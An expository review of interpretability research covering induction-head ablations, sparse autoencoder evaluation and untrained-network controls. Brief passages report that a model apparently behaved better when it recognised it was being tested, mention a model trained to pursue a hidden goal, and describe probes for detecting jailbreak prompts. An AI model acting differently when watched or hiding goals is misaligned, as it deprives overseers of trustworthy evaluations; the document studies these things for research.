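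Nine months later, *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) came close to the missing experiment. The team studied OPT-66B, a public model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads, on 14 language tasks. Removing heads one at a time was infeasible, so they estimated each head's importance from how strongly the model's loss responded to its output. They could remove about 70% of the heads, least important first, with little drop in accuracy. Heads that ranked high for induction also tended to rank high for importance, but the team didn't test the effect of switching off the induction heads as a group. By the definitions in the first section, the follow-up was "partly run" within a year.

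Others kept studying how induction heads form, often in toy settings. Singh and colleagues used controlled synthetic tasks in 2024, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads* describes a two-layer model with one head per layer. Researchers can follow such small models in detail, but can't use them to settle what the heads contribute in a large language model.

Crosbie and Shutova published the direct test in July 2024, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They ranked all the heads in two public models by induction score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their averages. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In one task, the model saw ten labelled examples and had to judge whether a four-letter string repeated a pair of letters, as K T K T does. Guessing would score about 50%.

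| Accuracy with ten examples | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of induction heads removed | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Random 1% removed | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% of induction heads removed | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Random 3% removed | 79.7% | 84.1% |

Removing about ten induction heads from Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads in total, wiped out most of what the model had gained from the examples. The effect was less even on ordinary language tasks, but usually larger than that of removing random heads. Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of few-shot learning, but warned that their design couldn't show whether other mechanisms also mattered.

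### The comparison with function-vector heads

By then, Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) had found a rival candidate in certain heads that carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. Adding this representation, a list of numbers called a function vector, to the model's activations can make the model perform the task with no examples.

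Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 public models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head for function vectors, they averaged its output over prompts with correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with that average. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.

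In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction and function-vector scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated, with function-vector heads typically ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing a model's strongest induction heads may therefore also remove some of its function-vector heads.

To separate induction heads from function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt used a method they call ablation with exclusion. When removing the top induction heads, they skipped any that were also in the top 2% of function-vector heads. Pythia 6.9B, for example, has 1,024 heads, so removing 50 induction heads would mean taking the 50 highest-ranked ones that were not among the roughly 20 strongest function-vector heads. They replaced the removed heads' outputs with averages, varied the share of heads removed from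 1% to 20%, and tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, in line with Crosbie and Shutova. But in models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as random removal. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model and the gap widened with size, so extrapolating from small models would have missed it.

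The ranking reversed on the 2022 measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, though the gap became less clear as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the large effects Olsson and colleagues found in small models, although the two studies used different models and ablations.

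Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the conflict with earlier work to the choice of measure. This can't explain their disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy. One likely reason is that induction heads and function-vector heads overlap. Another is the choice of tasks, since matching and copying help more with letter patterns than with most language tasks. In another experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only their induction-style attention. In Llama-3-8B, blocking it in the top 1% of heads cut accuracy on the repetition task from 91.3% to 65.3%. This suggests that the induction pattern itself matters, but the blocked positions included the examples' labels, which function-vector heads may also rely on. Repeating the letter tasks while leaving function-vector heads untouched would help decide between these explanations.

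### What changed and what still stands

Later work supports the split between the two measures. In October 2026, Kapl, Maile and colleagues applied the same ablations to a standard 3-billion-parameter model and two variants that copy or reuse layers (*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*). In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads hurt the token-based score more. The variants relied on induction heads more than the standard model did, so the balance between the two kinds of head depends on architecture as well as size.

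Kapl and colleagues also plotted the damage at each position in the text, and the plot helps explain the reversal. After the early tokens, the harm from removing function-vector heads stayed roughly level, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing. A score that subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another cancels any damage common to both, so an ablation that adds 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token leaves the score unchanged. In the standard model, removing function-vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads even late in the text. The 2022 score's support for induction heads in large models therefore comes partly from the subtraction.

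The original claim holds up best for tasks close to copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models (2025)* reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did badly but stayed above chance, and removing random heads had little effect. Copying also depends on MLPs. *Reading Without a Reader (2026)* found that, in eight small open models, removing the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head did comparable or greater damage than removing the head itself.

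Later evidence also supports the early burst of induction heads, but they may matter for a different reason. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that later carried function vectors had first behaved like induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy kept rising long after the induction heads had formed. These results are consistent with Olsson and colleagues' warning that the mechanism might change while their score stayed level. *From Copying to Composition (2026)* also reports results consistent with that warning. It followed a set of heads that favour copied answers in OLMo-2-7B, though it didn't choose them by induction score. The heads' direct contribution peaked at 0.71 nats after 9 billion training tokens and was below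 0.10 by 336 billion.

Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads, and proposed removing them during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. Within nine months, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying (2025)* described an attempt to remove induction heads during training. When the researchers reset the weights of emerging induction heads, the model grew more of them than usual. When they also reset the optimiser's record of those heads, training got stuck. Penalising the induction attention pattern didn't work either, because the model learned to read the same information from neighbouring positions. The proposed experiment may therefore be harder to run than it sounds.

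Yin and Steinhardt also asked whether there are other mechanisms, and *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes one. It studied prompts in which every sum is one too high and found heads that pass on the "add one" step much as an induction head passes on a token. None of these heads were function-vector heads.

### Why the tests came late

One possible explanation is that outsiders had no suitable models or tools. The dates mostly count against it.

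| Date | What was available or published |
|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2, a public model with up to 1.6 billion parameters |
| March 2022 | The claim by Olsson and colleagues, with Lieberum's check of two public models |
| 2022 | TransformerLens, the free software that Yin and Steinhardt later used for induction scores |
| December 2022 | The study of OPT-66B by Bansal and colleagues |
| 2023 | Pythia, a family of public models with saved stages of training |
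| 2023–2024 | The two papers on function vectors |
| July 2024 | The direct ablation by Crosbie and Shutova |
| February 2025 | The comparison by Yin and Steinhardt |

A small team could have run Crosbie and Shutova's basic design in 2022, though GPT-2 would have been a less convincing subject than Llama-3-8B. Four of Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models belong to the GPT-2 family, and the largest of those four is above the size at which induction heads stopped mattering more than random ones. The compute requirement in the 2022 footnote wasn't an obstacle either, because it applies to removing every head separately. Removing the top 1% of heads together takes one extra evaluation of the model, plus a few for the random control. Only the finding that heads change type during training wasn't possible until something like Pythia was available.

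Another explanation is that people thought the question was settled. Yin and Steinhardt describe the idea that induction heads explain few-shot learning as the "prevailing view", and Bansal and colleagues presented the overlap they found as reinforcing the 2022 argument. Olsson and colleagues had described their evidence as "preliminary and indirect", so any confidence that the question was settled came from later readers. But Yin and Steinhardt were looking back, and had reason to stress how widely people held the view they were challenging. Bansal and colleagues may have stopped at an overlap because they wanted to know how much of a model one can remove. The dates are compatible with people having thought the question was settled, but don't establish it.

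The dates also suggest that the most informative version of the test needed an idea that didn't exist in 2022. Until researchers had described function-vector heads, nobody could deliberately keep those heads intact while ablating induction heads, so a large-model test would probably have looked like Crosbie and Shutova's and seemed to confirm the claim. Yin and Steinhardt published their comparison within about two years of the first function-vector paper. Comparing few-shot accuracy with the token-based score, however, required no new idea, because Olsson and colleagues had already described both meanings of in-context learning in the original paper.

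## Sparse autoencoders: better scores first, tests of usefulness later

Researchers took more than two years to test the claim about induction heads directly in larger models, but only about a year to follow up a proposal in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022). That paper described three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, recover the hidden features from an ordinary model's activations, or combine the two. Recovering the features is a known mathematical problem called sparse coding, or dictionary learning. It means finding a set of directions such that every list of activations is close to a sum of just a few of them.

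By October 2023 two teams had done this for language models, both with SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reported that SAE directions scored higher on an automated measure of interpretability than directions from other methods. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The main SAE had 4,096 learned features, one of which responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The neuron that behaved most like this feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

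Before either paper came out, a team led by Lee Sharkey had published interim results with SAEs, and others had partly replicated them. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's team with focusing on SAEs while their own group was still trying several approaches.

The researchers gave up one of those approaches, building a model without superposition, because neurons can be polysemantic even without it. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features, never present together, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so training favours a neuron that responds to two unrelated features.

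### What an SAE is trained to do

An SAE turns a list of activations x into a longer list h, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from h. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form, which in slightly simpler notation is

h = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dh + d

training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The SAE learns the matrices E and D and the constants e and d. Researchers call each entry of h a latent, since it may not match a feature that the model uses. Each column of D is the direction for one latent. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the copy. The second is a penalty that adds up the sizes of the latents, and λ sets its weight. The columns of D have a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking h and enlarging D.

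Researchers usually judge the result by two numbers. Sparsity is the average number of latents active at once, written L0. For the quality of the copy they use either the squared error or a measure called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with the copy − loss with zeros) / (original loss − loss with zeros)

"Loss" here is the language model's prediction loss. Suppose it is 3.0 normally, 5.0 when a layer's activations are set to zero, and 3.2 when the SAE's copy replaces them. Loss recovered is then (3.2 − 5.0)/(3.0 − 5.0), or 90%. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with their main SAE and 94.5% with one that had 131,072 latents. They advised readers to take these figures with "a significant grain of salt", partly because each further gain may require many more features.

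A copy built from more latents is usually more accurate but has a higher L0, so researchers train SAEs at several levels of sparsity and plot the error against L0. A new design counts as an improvement if it has a lower error at the same L0.

### How both scores can improve without making an SAE more useful

The triangle from the first section, which stores three features as arrows in two dimensions, shows what can go wrong. Suppose one or two features are on at a time, and the six possible cases are equally common.

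A simple SAE has one latent for each arrow, which measures how far the stored numbers point along that arrow. With one feature on, the SAE's copy of the stored numbers is exact. With the first and second features on, the stored numbers are (0.5, 0.87) and the latents are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The copy is (0.25, 0.43), half the right length, so the squared error is 0.25.

A second SAE has six latents, one for each feature alone and one for each pair. Each latent doubles its reading and subtracts 1, so its output is zero whenever a neighbouring latent matches the input better. As a result, exactly one latent is active for each input, and the SAE reconstructs every input perfectly.

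| | Three latents | Six latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active latents (L0) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Average squared error | 0.125 | 0 |
| Cases in which the best single latent shows whether the first feature is on | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The second SAE does better on both scores. But to tell whether the first feature is on, you now have to combine three latents ("first alone", "first with second" and "first with third"). That is easy in the example because the features are known, but in a real model they aren't, and the SAE was meant to find the latents that belong to a concept.

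Karvonen and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE that reconstructs every input perfectly with one active latent and explains nothing. They also discuss a milder fault found in practice, feature absorption. A latent for words starting with S may fire on 95% of them and miss the rest, because more specific latents fire on those words instead. This leaves one fewer latent active, so training with a sparsity penalty encourages it.

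### What happened to the next steps

*Towards Monosemanticity* ends with a list of future work. The following table compares it with what came next, counting months from October 2023. The dates of the new designs come from a timeline by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

| Next step | On the list? | What followed | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Yes | A study of how SAEs scale (June 2024) and a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models (August 2024) | 8–10 |
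| Better designs and training methods | Yes | Six variants between April and July 2024, and another in December | 6–14 |
| Automated descriptions of features | Yes | Already in use in the 2023 paper; a method for describing millions of features came out in 2024 | 0–14 |
| Circuits made of SAE features | Only as a broader aim | A method for finding them (March 2024) | 5 |
| Comparison with simple methods on practical tasks | No | Narrow tests in September and October 2024, broad ones from January to March 2025 | 11–17 |

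Researchers ran the main items on the list soon, by the definitions in the first section. The list also included questions about attention layers and the theory of superposition, where progress is harder to date. An automatic count of uptake would therefore make this paper look like a great success. But the count would miss the comparison with simple methods, because nobody had written it down as a proposal, even though that comparison did the most to change researchers' opinion of SAEs.

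Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them, so they relied on inspecting features by hand, how often features fired, reconstruction error and toy models. Under future work, they wrote that they were "wandering in the dark" to some extent and asked how to recognise good features. They suggested automated descriptions and an abstract mathematical definition, but not a task on which SAEs would have to outperform another method.

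Some early work tried SAEs on tasks. The March 2024 work on circuits used them to remove gender bias from a classifier of people's professions. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text did well on the same task. When Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2025, they knew of only two earlier papers that reported SAEs failing to help on a practical task. In one, ordinary neurons separated geographical facts better than SAE latents. In the other, SAEs were worse than existing methods at removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model.

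### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing because people already use it to monitor models, and because SAEs had a plausible advantage. If each latent represents one concept, a probe that uses only a few latents should need less data and be less affected by misleading data.

They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they ran the text through the public model Gemma-2-9B and recorded the model's activations at the last token. Their SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all using the raw activations.

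The comparison simulates a researcher who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve this researcher's results on fresh test data. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would pick an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly.

They had expected little from SAEs under such easy conditions, so they made the tasks harder in four ways. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested probes on text unlike the training text. SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of these settings. In one failure, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but 0.64 on French translations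 of the prompts, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

In October 2024, a post from Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues later tried to find out why. The post used a single dataset and took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest value, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That could have been published as a fairly encouraging result, but the share fell to 8.7% when they gave the baseline a comparable improvement by using a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

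*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had worked hard on a baseline. They add that they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes it less likely that they neglected the SAE side of the comparison.

They also tested whether newer SAE designs were better for probing, comparing eight kinds released between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on the same layer of a smaller Gemma model. The newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence that improvements on the usual scores had not carried over to a practical task, though it covers only one task and one layer.

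### Detecting harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs. In an earlier progress update, the team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team published negative results from a single, more demanding probing task.

The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when the prompt contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training. The team trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. Some harmless prompts were also hard to classify because they contained a harmful request but only asked the model to do something innocent with it, such as repeat it in capitals.

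An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and more than 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. Probes using a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fitted it well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

In another experiment, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. Performance fell by about 0.001 on the training data, but by 0.048 on the new jailbreaks, or 0.039 with the SAEs trained on chat data. Part of the problem was therefore that the reconstruction had lost information from the original activations that mattered for the task. Such a loss would barely change a reconstruction score averaged over ordinary text.

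Smith and colleagues cautioned that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could lose to a linear probe. They had also used SAE latents to find and remove flaws in their data, which probably helped the linear probe. They described the results as disheartening but not enough on their own to change direction. Together with other negative results, they led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

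Those results are less independent than they look. Neel Nanda, who wrote the list of 200 open problems, co-wrote the DeepMind post, the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and *SAEBench*. Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote the first two. But both had worked on SAEs and had little reason to want them to fail.

### Steering, and a partial reversal in 2026

Steering means changing a model's activations as it generates text so that a chosen concept appears. Detecting a concept and producing it are different problems, so SAEs could be poor at one and good at the other. In *AxBench*, a January 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering.

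More than a year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. They used labelled examples to choose and name the latents to steer with, and SAEs then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small set of extra weights. Much of the earlier failure may therefore have come from picking the wrong latent or describing it badly, rather than from the directions themselves.

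This weakens the case against SAEs for steering, but it also removes part of their appeal, which was that they find concepts without labels. Anyone with labelled examples can also use simpler supervised methods. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that keeping very few latents active may not be crucial for steering. If so, sparsity, one of the two measures that designers had worked to improve, matters less for steering than they assumed.

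### Measuring usefulness, and checking the measurements

In March 2025 Karvonen and colleagues released *SAEBench*, which evaluates SAEs on eight tests. These include loss recovered, automated descriptions, detecting a concept with a few latents, changing one fact without disturbing related ones, and removing unwanted knowledge. The team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that better scores on the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on the other tests.

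The Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and detailed concepts at the same time in nested groups of latents, is the clearest example. It was somewhat worse than its main rivals at reconstructing activations at a given sparsity, yet it did best on five of the eight tests. A team that judged designs by reconstruction alone might have discarded it. The original 2023 design was the worst at reconstruction, but when unusually many of its latents were active, it was the best at detecting a concept with a single latent.

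Larger SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately and had latents that were easier to describe, but most designs became worse at separating concepts as they grew. This is probably because a wider SAE spreads one concept over several latents, as in the triangle example.

These rankings are less certain than they seemed in 2025. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of the benchmark's measures, including one added after publication. Chanin reran them on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked their scores during training, and tried some on artificial data with known features. Two measures, SCR and TPP, could give worse scores the longer an SAE trained, and Chanin concluded that nobody should use them to evaluate SAEs. SCR and TPP are two of the five tests the Matryoshka design had won.

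Most other measures were too noisy to separate similar SAEs. For single-latent probing, repeated runs on one SAE had a standard deviation of 0.009, so two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. Chanin also trained four close variants of one design, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, four of which measured reconstruction.

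This helps explain why researchers spent so long on reconstruction. Reconstruction scores clearly showed the effect of every small design change, while measures closer to practical use were often noisy. The most reliable practical measure was a version of the probing test by Kantamneni and colleagues, which used 113 datasets instead of the original five. Their experiment began as a check on SAEs and became one of the better tools for improving them.

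### DeepMind's retrospective

In December 2025 the DeepMind team criticized its own earlier choices about SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to turn any activation into something readable. It felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether this would work. Researchers had applied SAEs to very large models without anything breaking, and new designs had reduced the error. But nobody could say how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error would let people do.

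The team thought it would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks, and gave its own probing study as an example. It had predicted that probes built from a few latents would cope better with unfamiliar data. The prediction largely failed, and the team learned more from that result than from the improvements in reconstruction. It still considered SAEs a powerful way to find things that nobody was looking for, but recommended building a dataset and using simpler methods when the target is known.

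A later case supported the same conclusion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction in its activations linked to this recognition, its misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. According to the DeepMind team, SAEs did not beat this kind of simple steering at the task.

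The retrospective is biased, since the team wrote it to argue for proxy tasks as a general policy. It was also easier in 2025 than in 2023 to say which experiment would have been informative.

### Did scaling have to come first?

Improving SAEs' scores before testing their usefulness can reasonably be defended, because in 2023 nobody knew whether SAEs would work on large models. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, applied to a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the model. If SAEs had proved impossible to train on large models, testing their usefulness on a tiny one would have had little value.

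Small models are also poor subjects for such tests. Karvonen and colleagues ran their benchmark on models with 160 million and 2 billion parameters, and the measures that depend on human concepts gave substantially different patterns for the two. They think this is because the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly. A one-layer model probably would not have had a concept of harmful intent to find.

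The dates partly support this defence. The public SAEs for Gemma 2 came out in August 2024, and Kantamneni et al. and the DeepMind team both used them in studies published about half a year later. Outsiders could hardly have run the same tests much earlier without paying to train their own SAEs.

The defence is weaker for the new designs. Researchers published six of them between April and July 2024, before either of the narrow practical tests had appeared. A first comparison with a linear probe needed only one good SAE on a medium-sized model, and designers could have learned from a poor result what to fix. But a negative result from the 2023 design alone would have been easy to blame on that design. Kantamneni and colleagues could rule out that explanation only because they had eight designs to compare.

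### Finding things nobody was looking for

Most comparisons so far test how well each method detects or produces a known concept. SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, and several results from 2025 support this. DeepMind's team noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded without learning anything about harm. The team doubted that they would have caught this with linear probes alone.

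Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent often didn't match the labels, and when they inspected the mismatches, it was often the label that was wrong. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. On the sentences with wrong labels, the latent was much more accurate than logistic regression on the raw activations.

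In another dataset, a latent that fired on punctuation showed the researchers that AI-written texts usually ended in a full stop and human ones more often in a space. They then showed that an ordinary probe could have led them to both problems. But they had already found both with an SAE, and it is easier to show that a baseline can find a problem when the problem is already known. SAE latents are also quick to look up on existing websites, whereas each probe takes extra work to interpret.

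The retrospective adds other discoveries, including evidence that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and that they sometimes plan ahead. These are harder to weigh because nobody ran the same open-ended search with another method. An exercise from March 2025 came closer to a fair comparison. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. SAEs helped them succeed, but semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was also a good baseline.

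## Testing interpretability methods on untrained networks

The previous section compared SAEs with simpler methods on the same model. An untrained-network control instead applies the same method to a model with random weights, to test whether the output looks as convincing as it does for the trained model.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of noise give about 50 false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods find plausible explanations in random networks.

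### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Researchers applied this method to deep image classifiers in 2013, and several variants existed by 2017. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (October 2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned.

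"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, in 17 steps, working back from the output until no learned weights were left. At each step it compared the new saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the classifier's output, with the original. The maps from plain gradients and a method called GradCAM changed, as they should. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only the positive gradients, and Guided GradCAM showed no change, even when the whole network was random.

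In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave a mixed result. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 3 and 2. If the trained network's gradients are 1, −2, 1 and 0.5, the map is (0, 0, 3, 1). If a random network's gradients are −0.5, 1, −1 and 2, the map is (0, 0, −3, 4). The signs differ, but both maps highlight the same two pixels because the others are zero in the image. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When they ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps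 of randomization.

They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that uses no trained model. The methods that failed the tests produced the maps that looked most like this output.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the 2018 result depends on the images. In a picture of one bird, an edge detector finds the bird's outline, but a correct explanation may also need to highlight that outline. The paper therefore used images containing two objects and trained a separate model to identify each one. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that each model had learned to identify, and its maps for a random network looked different, so it passed. Its failure in 2018 doesn't show that the method ignores the model in every setting.

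### Probes

Researchers began training probes on the intermediate layers of networks in 2016, and some were using untrained networks as a baseline by 2018. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that their best trained models beat an untrained one by only a few percentage points when the probes were trained on all the labelled data. They suspected that the probes were memorising which words went with which labels.

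A year later, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this memorisation directly in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their control randomises the labels instead of the network. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its tag.

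selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise.

Hewitt and Liang also ran both probes on an untrained network that received ELMo's word representations as input.

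| Part-of-speech tagging | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Hidden-layer probe: accuracy | Hidden-layer probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer are hardly more accurate than probes on the untrained network, but they are more selective. This suggests that they rely less on recognising individual words and more on something the model has learned. An untrained-network control that measured only accuracy would have missed this difference.

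Control tasks can also give a misleading measure of a probe's selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the paper, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. A representation that makes words easy to identify also makes random word labels easier to learn.

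### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers tested SAEs on random weights almost from the start. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded that training had given the original model richer structure than the data alone would produce, and invited readers to look at the features themselves.

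This was good evidence about one small model, but it came mostly from the researchers' own inspection. As researchers moved to larger models with far more latents, they relied more on automated scores, and nobody knew whether those scores would also differ between trained and random models.

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: one with all its weights redrawn at random, one with all but the trained word embeddings redrawn, and the model as it was before training. They trained SAEs on each version and sampled 100 latents per SAE. A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples, then used the description to judge whether the highlighted words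 in other examples had activated the latent.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at most layers. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. To check the scoring, Heap and colleagues replaced a trained model's word embeddings with random noise, drawn afresh each time a word appeared. Scores fell almost to chance, so the procedure doesn't score everything highly.

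The results are compatible with the 2023 comparison. According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores had separated the trained and random versions of the one-layer model, and in their own experiments the gap was wider for small models than for large ones. Like Bricken and colleagues, they found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A latent that fires only on "span" is easy to describe, so it can get a high score without reflecting anything the network learned.

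### What a random network passes on

Text has structure before any network processes it, and random weights don't necessarily destroy that structure. SAE results on untrained networks therefore don't show that SAEs find nothing real in trained ones, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim this.

The triangle from the first section shows why. Its three features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose a random layer turns each pair of numbers (a, b) into (2a + b, b). The directions become (2, 0), (−0.13, 0.87) and (−1.87, −0.87). The triangle is now lopsided, but each feature still has its own direction, and an SAE could find all three. In general, if x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features, then a layer with weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions of the features but leaves z the same.

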